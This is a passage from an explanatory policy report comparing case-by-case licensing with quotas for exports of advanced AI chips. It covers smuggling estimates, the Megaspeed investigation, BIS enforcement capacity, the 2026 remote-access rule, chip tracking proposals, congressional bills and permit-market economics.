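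Officials have good reasons to keep parts of a licence file secret, since the file may contain intelligence or a customer's business plans. Those reasons don't cover the general limits officials apply. BIS could have announced its limit of 75,000 chips per customer without revealing anything about Tencent or Alibaba.

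## Which method is easier to enforce?

A quota looks easier to enforce because officials only have to compare a total with a limit, but a correct total is hard to get. Neither method works well if officials can't tell where chips go after delivery.

A licensing officer needs accurate information about one buyer's owners, customers and plans for the chips, and a mistake affects only that sale. A quota requires less information about each buyer, but officials need it from every seller and reseller and for every site, and one missing source makes the chip total wrong.

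The AI Diffusion Rule would have been hard to enforce for small orders, because it limited each buyer's yearly total but not the number of shipments (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). If four sellers had each shipped 500 H100s to one buyer in one year, the buyer would have exceeded its limit of about 1,700, but no seller would have known unless the buyer admitted it. BIS could have added up the sellers' reports, but only after the chips had shipped. The public dashboard of country allocations would not have helped, because it counted only licensed sales.

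### How controls fail

Controls on chips mainly fail in four ways. A false end user buys chips for somebody the rules exclude. A buyer splits a large order into purchases small enough to escape review. A buyer resells chips after delivery. An excluded company rents chips over a network while the chips stay where they are allowed to be.

| Failure | Case-by-case licensing | Standing quota |
|---|---|---|
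| False end user | Officials may notice if they investigate the owners | The buyer gets its chips, but the total stays within the limit |
| Split orders | Officials miss them if small orders are exempt | Officials catch them if they add up all purchases by the same owner |
| Resale | Officials can forbid it, but have to check afterwards | The total no longer shows where the chips are |
| Remote access | Officials can ask who will rent the chips | A quota on purchases misses it |

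Replacing licences with a quota would fix only the splitting of orders, and only if officials could tell which buyers have the same owner. Finding that out would take much of the research that a quota is supposed to spare them. Officials would have a better chance of catching false end users if they replaced a quota with licences. Neither change would stop resale or remote access, because either can begin long after officials approve the purchase.

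A quota has the advantage of limiting smuggling even when no smugglers are caught. If a country can import only 50,000 chips, smugglers can divert at most 50,000 new ones through it, however convincing their paperwork is.

### How much smuggling is there?

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. It estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's. It is also about eight times the roughly 80,000 H200s that Nvidia may have sold to China under licence in the three months to October 2026.

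Epoch blended two estimates. For the first, it listed alleged cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected cases. The resulting median was about 530,000. For the second, Epoch used journalists' interviews with sellers in China's grey market, multiplying the number of sellers by the amount each one sells to get about 700,000.

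The first estimate relies heavily on two cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees of the server maker Supermicro, which together account for almost 90% of the alleged total. It also depends on how much diversion goes undetected. Epoch's median guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter is detected. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be a million at a detection rate of 10% and 125,000 at a rate of 80%.

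Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) put the median for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, compared with Epoch's 169,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS one, and Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s, either of which would exceed the top of Epoch's range. But SemiAnalysis published its estimate in November 2026, so it may include almost a year of smuggling that Epoch's does not. SemiAnalysis also did not publish a number of chips, and if its 1.5 gigawatts includes the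 rest of the servers and their cooling, there would be fewer chips than Tom's Hardware calculated.

Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). That could be true of the shipments prosecutors have specified. In the Supermicro case, where the defendants have not been convicted, prosecutors allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers, but they specify only about $510 million of shipments to China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* stresses this distinction. On Epoch's figures, $510 million of those servers is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.13% of the world's stock. Court cases also reveal little about undetected smuggling.

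Trade statistics suggest more chip smuggling than shipping documents do. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. The nonprofit C4ADS could trace only $13.4 million of diverted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in shipping documents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

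This evidence shows that smuggling is substantial, but not whether it is rising or falling under the 2026 licensing policy, because Epoch's estimate ends before that policy began.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch quotes. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch lists the missing 50,000, which are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, as possibly diverted. The gap doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that nobody did.

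The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents and the Singaporean authorities visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, an executive at the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the same month. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments confirmed all this in a statement on 17 November 2026 but announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

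The no-sell list may not have stopped the supply. The New York Times found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight more months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to the Entity List. Exporters now need a licence to sell them anything covered by BIS's export rules, and applications face a presumption of denial, as The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* explains. One of the seven is Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that had lent Megaspeed money. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba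 subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls.

Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, and BIS also disagree about how much the listing covers. McGuire points out that it lacks the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made products containing American technology. BIS replies that it is now unlawful to sell Megaspeed any advanced AI chip, wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

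The Megaspeed case shows what can happen without either licensing or quotas, so it should not be counted as a failure of licensing. Until November 2026, exporters generally did not need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore unless the buyer had a parent company in China or another restricted country.

The Diffusion Rule's quota would probably have limited the damage. Malaysia's allocation of 790 million TPP would have covered about 21,900 of Nvidia's B200 chips over three years, and Epoch thinks that most of Megaspeed's missing chips were B200s. Losing 50,000 chips through Malaysia alone would have been difficult, even if nobody had suspected Megaspeed. However, Megaspeed also had companies in Singapore and Thailand, which would have had their own national allocations, and chips exported before 2025 would not have counted against the quota. Any chips Megaspeed did take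 would have left less of Malaysia's quota for honest buyers.

### Inspections abroad

BIS checks chips abroad by sending export control officers to visit buyers. Officers may visit before a licence decision to check that the buyer is genuine, or after delivery to check that the goods are where they should be. They can also inspect goods that never needed a licence, according to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, so a government that replaced licences with quotas could keep inspecting.

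BIS had only 11 officers abroad in 2025, according to congress.wiki (2025), a website that summarises bills. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that the agency completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and that these officers did about 88% of them. That is nearly 150 checks per officer, or about three a week, for everything BIS controls. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (2026) found that officers do post-delivery checks on less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year.

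This low percentage matters less for large chip sales than for most goods. BIS had approved only 21 applications to sell AI chips to China by May 2026, so a few officers could have visited every buyer if the Chinese government had let them in. Checking a quota is more work, because officials can only confirm a country's total by counting the chips at every site that might have some. They would probably have to rely on samples and owners' inventories instead.

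An inspection can fail even when it takes place. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants used replica servers to deceive inspectors.

BIS asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, up from $235 million the year before, and wants to station 40 more officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. At the 2025 rate, 51 officers could do about 7,500 checks a year. Staff in Washington would have to follow up on the officers' findings, but BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that investigators already had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

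Congress may also pay people to report smuggling. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An employee may already know that a buyer is a front, while an inspector would need much longer to establish it. The House has not yet passed the bill.

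### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring a licence to supply some of the data centres that rent to such companies.

The requirement applies when a supplier knows that a data centre outside the United States is giving, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. It covers companies with their headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each with 72 chips, would exceed the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

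BIS counts capacity at several data centres together if a physical or digital network lets them operate as a single pool, so a provider can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's chips over connected buildings. But nobody adds up what a customer rents from unconnected providers.

The law firms' summaries also leave some doubt about whose use counts towards the threshold. Katten describes a threshold for each restricted customer and advises data centres to track computing power per customer group, while Holland & Knight refers to access for such companies in the plural. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 500 H100s from one provider, each would be under the threshold, but their combined computing power would be more than six times the threshold.

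Above the threshold, officials review applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not said what factors they will consider. The rule combines a quantity threshold with individual licensing, but it is not a quota, because officials can approve any amount above the threshold.

The rule also makes suppliers responsible for checking their customers' customers. A company selling chips to a data centre should find out whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. The checks also cover customers from other countries if those customers train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one.

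If a Spanish data centre with 5,000 H100s rents 600 of them to a Chinese company, the total is 9.5 million TPP and the rule requires no licence. If the company later rents another 200, the total rises to 12.7 million TPP, and the data centre needs permission even though its chips arrived long before. BIS treats this change of use as a new transfer, which an approval covering only the original sale would miss.

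BIS now says that an older control has required exporters to get a licence since 2023 if a restricted company will remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing power. A data centre with 1,000 H100s would therefore need a licence to rent 600 of them to a Chinese company, although the same rental from the larger Spanish site would not require one.

Companies may challenge BIS's authority to regulate rentals. The agency previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and supported a bill giving it power over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This history would help a company arguing that BIS had exceeded its powers. The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, since their chips have not been exported.

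A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Shipments to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports them to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The reports must identify the buyer, its ultimate parent, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to National Law Review (2026). BIS could now combine these reports with its records of licensed shipments to keep a running total for each country, which is much of what it would need to run a quota there.

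Data centres that already provide restricted companies with more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. That is tight, because BIS can take 90 days to process an application and took 62 on average in 2025. The rule leaves unclear what happens to a data centre that applies on time but gets no answer.

### Tracking chips after delivery

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. It would help most with a quota, which requires officials to keep a running total. Under licensing, it would show whether a buyer still claimed to have the chips it had permission to buy. A similar check on Megaspeed compared import records with an inventory and found that 50,000 chips were missing. Governments could build a registry now from sales records and inspections. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data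 centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. But a registry relies on what owners report, so somebody still has to check it.

Location verification would make some of those checks automatic. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is less informative, because either distance or network congestion could cause it. The method could reveal that chips have left the country, but not that a Chinese company is renting them.

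Tracking AI chips will probably be feasible soon. Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could implement the tracking Congress was considering, although its trade association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, but it has confirmed that it is developing a tool to locate its chips.

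A time-limited hardware licence would go further, because the chip would stop working unless its digital permission was renewed from time to time. Under case-by-case licensing, officials could refuse to renew the permission of a buyer that had broken its conditions. Under a quota, the permission could cover a fixed number of operations, so that the chip enforced the limit. The licence would also work against resale if the new owner could not get a renewal.

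*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one design that spreads small security circuits across a chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. But nobody has publicly shown a working prototype of this kind of metering. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. Work started in 2026 would therefore not be widely effective until the early 2030s, and chips already sold would lack the feature.

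| Tool | Main use | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Measuring how much each customer rents | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Keeping a quota's total and checking licensed buyers | Possible now, but depends on honest reports |
| Checks on cloud customers' owners | Finding restricted users | Feasible for one provider, harder across several |
| Location verification | Detecting chips that have moved | Nvidia has a tool in development |
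| Time-limited hardware licence | Stopping use after permission ends | Needs research and new chips |

For remote access, billing records may be the most useful of these. Providers already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which is close to what the November rule requires them to count. But each provider sees only what customers rent from it, so a company can rent from several without any of them knowing its total.

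### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a way to detect diversion. It would also make companies report unauthorised chip movements to the Commerce Department. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

Its sponsors present it as a requirement to verify location, but the committee's text lets the department choose how. Either periodic audits at the buyer's site or signals from the chip would be enough, and companies would not have to install tracking or a remote off switch. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, which would let a buyer prepare for them. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is sound, especially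 given the allegation about replica servers. Audits would also require far more inspectors than BIS now has, unless companies did the audits themselves.

Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 congressional leaders cleared the bill, with few changes, for the same defence package as the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill is not yet law. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that were feasible on the day the act became law. That wording favours audits and location signals over hardware licences, which do not exist yet.

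## How should a quota be divided, and should holders be allowed to trade it?

The AI Diffusion Rule would have given each middle-group country an equal quota and filled it in the order applications arrived. Officials could divide a total in several other ways, and each favours different buyers.

| Rule | Who gains most | What happens to a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Past use | Companies that already own many chips | It gets nothing unless officials reserve a share |
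| Equal shares | Small holders, relative to their size | It gets a full share once officials recognise it |
| Population | Large, poor countries | A country gets its share even if it has no AI industry |
| First come, first served | Buyers with money and plans ready | It gets whatever is left |
| Stated need | Buyers that exaggerate | It can claim as much as anyone else |
| Auction | Rich buyers, and the government that collects the money | It can enter at any time if it can raise the funds |
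| Domestic priority | Domestic buyers | A domestic newcomer goes ahead of all foreign buyers |

Economists call division by past use "grandfathering". *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives the usual formula from pollution markets. Each company gets its past use multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, which the regulator lowers over time. If the number is 0.9, a company that used 40,000 chips gets 36,000, and a new company gets none.

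Grandfathering gives buyers who expect it a reason to buy more beforehand. Most car makers use a version called turn-and-earn, in which a dealer earns one car next period by selling one now. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, modelled two dealers and found that both push up their sales when cars are plentiful, to earn a bigger share if cars become scarce. Because both do it, neither gains a larger share. The manufacturer profits, but when capacity is very tight, the dealers lose more than it gains. If a government announced that next year's chip quota would follow this year's purchases, companies would have the same reason to buy chips they didn't need yet. Basing the shares on a year that has already ended avoids this, though it penalises companies that have grown since. Some car makers give new dealers extra cars to get them started, and a regulator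 could set aside chips for new companies in the same way.

Equal shares help newcomers more, but a company could get a second share by splitting itself in two unless officials trace ownership. Between countries, equal shares ignore size. Shares based on population would give India about 2,000 times as much as Luxembourg. Many populous countries lack the electricity and data centres to use such a share soon, so for now it would be valuable to them mainly if they could sell it.

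An auction gives the chips to the buyers who will pay most, who may not be the ones who need them most. The economist Martin Weitzman compared a market price with equal rations in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977). He measured how far each departs from what people would buy if they all had the same income. In his model, the market does better if differences in need account for more than half of the variation in demand, and rationing does better if differences in income do. An auction would therefore work better between Microsoft and Google, whose bids would mostly depend on how well each could use the chips, than between Microsoft and a university, whose bids would mostly depend on how much money each had.

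An auction also raises public revenue and, like the levy on H200 sales, leaves companies less to gain from lobbying. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares the permit auctions proposed in a scenario called Plan A to a tax on capital that funds a universal dividend.

### Why buyers overstate their needs

Suppose two buyers each need 60 chips and the seller has 100. The seller shares them out in proportion to orders, so if both order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 90 and the other still orders 60, they receive:

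100 × 90 ÷ 150 = 60

100 × 60 ÷ 150 = 40

The first buyer gets everything it needs by exaggerating, and the second, which ordered honestly, is 20 short. If the second buyer also orders 90, each gets 50 again, and both have a reason to order even more. Orders can keep rising until they no longer show how much anyone needs.

Cachon and Lariviere prove in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* that a broad class of sharing rules has this fault. Other rules lead buyers to order exactly what they need. One such rule guarantees each buyer an equal share and passes any unwanted part to the others. Both buyers above are then guaranteed 50, and neither gets more by ordering 90.

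No rule that produces honest orders also maximises the buyers' total profits, though. If the first buyer earned twice as much from each chip as the second, moving ten chips to it would raise their combined profit, but equal guarantees would keep them at 50 each. Inflated orders can even help by leading a supplier to build more capacity. A government that sets a quota for security reasons gets no such benefit, and inflated orders make it harder for it to tell how tight the quota is.

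A regulator can discourage exaggeration by making buyers pay for whatever they are allocated. The buyer that ordered 90 would then risk paying for 30 chips it didn't need if the other buyer dropped out.

### The GAIN AI Act

Under the Senate text of U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company that wanted a licence to sell advanced data-centre chips to China or another country of concern would first have to offer them to Americans through a public notice. American buyers would have at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips, then another 15 to take real steps towards buying them. Senator Jim Banks introduced the bill with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators from both parties.

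The seller would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for these or similar chips, that it couldn't foresee the sale causing one within 12 months, and that it wasn't offering foreign buyers better terms. BIS would have to refuse any application without the certification.

The bill puts American buyers ahead of Chinese buyers, but if three American companies wanted the same chips, officials would have no power to choose between them, so the seller would decide. A start-up could ask for a small part of a shipment, but the seller could still prefer a customer that buys every year. The bill would also let large American cloud companies send chips to their own data centres in most other countries without a licence, if they met security standards and kept at least half of their computing power in the United States.

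Banks argued that the United States should use its technology to strengthen its own economy and security before sending it to adversaries, according to MeriTalk. MacKenzie wrote in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also supported the bill and compared advanced chips to a jet engine for American AI.

Critics thought the GAIN AI Act would hurt American chipmakers. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that foreign buyers would offer less for chips they might lose at the last minute, and that regulators could blame a seller for a backlog nobody had predicted. In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell calls the bill protectionism and says there was no shortage for it to solve.

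Howell's point about shortages has held up poorly, since by spring 2026 chips were the main limit on new data centres. Brookings had also played down the need for chips, but the Amazon executive it quoted on electricity shortages added that the bottleneck might later "move to chips".

The bill's effect would depend on how scarce chips are. When chips are plentiful, few Americans would use their right of first refusal, so Chinese buyers would be little affected. During a shortage, a chipmaker with American customers waiting could not honestly sign the certification, so the bill would nearly ban sales to China, which some of its sponsors would probably welcome.

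The Senate passed the measure in its annual defence bill in October 2025, by 77 votes to 20. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had urged Republican senators to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, and Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, as Eastland reports. Congress left it out of the final law, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026) reported that Banks was still promoting it as a separate bill in March 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

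Part of the idea survived. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales adopted the bill's core principles. The AI OVERWATCH Act, now slated for this year's defence package, would require the Commerce Department to certify that exports of less advanced chips won't undermine American supply. Neither the rule nor the Act gives an American company the right to step in and buy a particular shipment.

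### Trading, saving and losing permits

Trading lets companies correct a poor division. In the example of five companies with equal shares, E could sell its 15,000 spare permits to A, which is 20,000 short, and both would be better off. The original division still determines who gets paid, so companies will lobby over it even if they expect to trade afterwards.

Letting holders trade permits freely conflicts with security screening, because a front company can buy them as easily as anyone else. Officials could review every transfer, but they would then be licensing purchases case by case again. Restricting trade to buyers they have already vetted would take less work.

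Some markets let holders bank permits, or save them for later years. Banking helps a company whose data centre is late, and it removes the rush to buy at the end of the year. But it also lets purchases bunch together. If a country with a quota of 100,000 chips a year uses only 70,000 in each of three years, it can buy 190,000 in the fourth. Bunching hardly matters for a pollutant that does its damage slowly, but it could matter a lot for chips if the danger comes from one very large cluster.

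Expiry prevents this build-up, but companies may then buy chips they barely need before their permits expire. A compromise is to let holders save a limited share of their permits for one year.

A dominant company may also buy permits to keep them from rivals. Suppose each extra chip would earn a start-up $5,000 but, by increasing competition, reduce the dominant company's profit by $8,000. The dominant company would pay up to $8,000 for the permit even if it never bought the chip, so it would outbid the start-up. Expiry makes this more expensive because the company has to buy new permits every year. A limit on how many permits one owner may hold is a more direct remedy, but it works only if officials can tell which subsidiaries belong to the same owner.

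### A permit market for running models

Bornstein and Bedi designed a permit market to save energy and help smaller AI companies. It would limit the power companies use for inference, which means running finished models for customers. They leave out training because they fear a cap on it would harm research. Officials would need a way to tell training from inference, since the same chips can do both.

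Each company would get a free power allowance every year:

A = O × B × C

Here A is the allowance and O is the company's output, measured in arithmetic operations. B is a benchmark for how much power one operation should take, and C is an adjustment that the regulator can raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish monopolistic behaviour. If the company really uses E units of power per operation, its allowance covers this many operations:

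F = A ÷ E

If B and C are both 1, a company with an output of 1,000 operations gets an allowance of 1,000 units of power. If it uses 0.8 units per operation, the allowance covers 1,250 operations, and the company can sell or bank the surplus. If it uses 1.25 units per operation, the allowance covers only 800, so the company has to buy permits or cut back.

The permits are free because companies that had to pay for them might move abroad. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal shares because a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn some of them away.

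They prove that companies perform fewer operations under this market than without it. In their model, more operations make an AI system more accurate, with diminishing returns, but each one costs money. A company that performs x operations suffers a loss of 1/xᵏ from its system's errors and pays ax to run it, where k describes how fast errors fall and a is the cost per operation. It does best at:

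x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

Once permits trade at a price b, every operation uses up a permit that the company could have sold. Its cost rises from a to a + b:

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is lower whenever b is above zero. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the company cuts its operations from 10 to about 7.1.

The answer doesn't depend on F, the size of the allowance. The reduction comes entirely from the assumed price, so a tax of b per operation would have the same effect. In a real market, the price would depend on how many permits the regulator issued. If it issued too many, the price would fall to zero and there would be no reduction. The model also covers only one year and assumes that a company can trade any number of permits without moving the price, which rules out a dominant buyer.

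The allocation formula raises a bigger doubt. Because O is the company's own output, running more operations now would earn it more permits later, as with turn-and-earn. For a company exactly at the benchmark, those extra permits could cancel most of the price it paid, which a one-year model misses. If every company doubled its output, the regulator would eventually issue twice as many permits. The scheme would reward efficiency, but it wouldn't cap the total unless the regulator also fixed the sum of all allowances. Only companies above a certain size would receive permits, so the academics and small start-ups that Bornstein and Bedi want to help might have none to sell.

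### Risk-weighted permits and the EU's mistake

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Joel Christoph, 2026) proposes permits for the compute used in training. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in each period. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer, so one with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system, and auction revenue would help pay for audits and infrastructure in poorer countries.

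Christoph gives no figures for the multipliers, but if they ranged from 0.8 to 1.5, the safest developer would need 80 permits for a run of 100 units and the riskiest would need 150. A hundred permits could then cover anything from 67 to 125 units of compute, depending on who used them. Varying the requirement this way makes sense if the evaluators can measure risk. If they can't, the regulator loses control of total compute for little gain in safety, and developers have a strong reason to lobby the evaluators. Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, and that developers might split up runs to stay below the threshold.

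The European Union's carbon market opened in 2005 with more permits than polluters needed, and the price crashed. A company has little reason to cut pollution when spare permits cost almost nothing. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the scheme have now fallen by roughly 47%. Christoph doesn't say how much of that fall came from the permits rather than other causes, such as cheaper renewable energy.

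He concludes that an imperfect market is worth starting because regulators can fix it later. That argument is weaker for chips, because a company keeps the chips it bought under a loose quota even after officials tighten the quota. If it can bank permits, it can also use its surplus in the stricter years. A chip regulator therefore has more reason to start with a low quota, especially if it bases the quota on companies' own forecasts of what they need.

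### Should the government fix the price or the quantity?

A regulator could tax chips instead of issuing permits. If it knew exactly what chips were worth to companies and how much harm they did, either method could achieve the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked which works better when the regulator is unsure of the costs.

His model concerns something the regulator wants more of, such as clean air. For chips, that would be restraint, meaning the chips companies do without. The cost of restraint is what the missing chips would have been worth to companies, and its benefit is the harm avoided. His result is:

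Δ ≈ σ²B″ ÷ (2C″²) + σ² ÷ (2C″)

- Δ is the expected advantage of fixing the price. If it is negative, fixing the quantity is better.
- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the value to companies of the last chip they give up.
- C″ is how quickly that marginal cost rises as companies give up more chips.
- B″ is how quickly the marginal benefit changes. It is negative, because each further chip given up prevents less harm than the one before.

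Suppose σ and C″ are both 2. Under a tax, a typical error makes companies miss the intended quantity by σ ÷ C″, or one unit. Letting them adjust saves them 1 in costs, the second term of the formula. If B″ is −1, the expected damage from missing the intended quantity is 0.5, so the tax is better by 0.5. If B″ is −6, the expected damage is 3, so the quota is better by 2. The quota is better whenever marginal harm changes faster than marginal cost.

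Uncertainty about the harm from AI chips affects a tax and a quota equally, so it doesn't favor either one unless the harm and the cost of restricting chips move together. A breakthrough in AI could make chips both more valuable and more dangerous. Companies would then pay the tax and buy more chips just when the risk was higher, which strengthens the case for a quota.

Taxes have an advantage over quotas when there are many independent producers, because those that can cut back most cheaply do most of the cutting. This matters less for the large AI companies, which use similar chips for similar work, and tradable permits would provide much of the same benefit anyway.

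Some harms from compute rise gradually. A data centre that uses more electricity may push up its neighbours' bills, with no obvious point at which the damage jumps. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss taxing that electricity, which utilities already meter, and using the money to compensate residents or improve the grid. They warn that companies might move to places with lower taxes.

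The case for a quota is stronger if compute becomes much more dangerous above some level. One of Weitzman's examples is the amount of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. Officials who restrict chip exports to China often reason similarly, and the Diffusion Rule tied its company limits to the clusters needed to train the most advanced models.

But nobody has shown how many chips it takes for the danger to start, and that number falls as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 50,000 and 500,000, expected harm rises steadily across that range, and Weitzman's formula favours a tax. His argument for a quota holds only if the regulator knows roughly where the danger starts.

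A cautious regulator might still prefer a quota to a tax. A tax fails if the buyers willing to pay the most are also the most dangerous, because they will pay it and keep buying. A foreign army, for example, would pay almost anything. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, shows that a regulator who can't rule out this link between danger and willingness to pay, and who plans for the worst case, does best by capping how much each buyer can have. The same reasoning counts against free trading, which would let the keenest buyers accumulate permits.

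Regulators who fear very high permit prices sometimes add a price ceiling, promising to sell extra permits to anyone who will pay a set amount. Suppose a quota allows 100,000 chips and the ceiling is $10,000 per permit. If companies want 140,000 chips even at that price, the regulator sells 40,000 more permits and collects $400 million. When demand is this strong, the quota works like a tax, because companies can buy as many permits as they want at the set price. That is a sensible compromise if the harm grows gradually, as with higher electricity bills. But if the danger jumps at 120,000 chips, the ceiling lets the total pass the level that the quota was meant to prevent.

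For this reason, *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a market for AI agents' compute budgets, uses a fixed safety limit instead of the market for catastrophic or irreversible harm. The Substack writer felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, combines a hard cap on the compute AI companies use for research with a progressive tax below it. A regulator can also provide some relief from high prices by holding a fixed reserve of extra permits. If it had 15,000 to sell at $10,000 each, the total could never exceed 115,000, but the price could still rise above $10,000 once the reserve sold out.

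## How would each method limit the training of the most powerful models?

Export controls do not limit what AI companies do inside the United States. A developer in Texas can buy as many chips as it can afford and train a model of any size on them. Proposals to change this come mostly from researchers who fear that companies will soon build AI systems that nobody can control. Some proposals would license purchases or training runs, others would set a fixed quota, and the most detailed one would do both.

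### A licence or a budget

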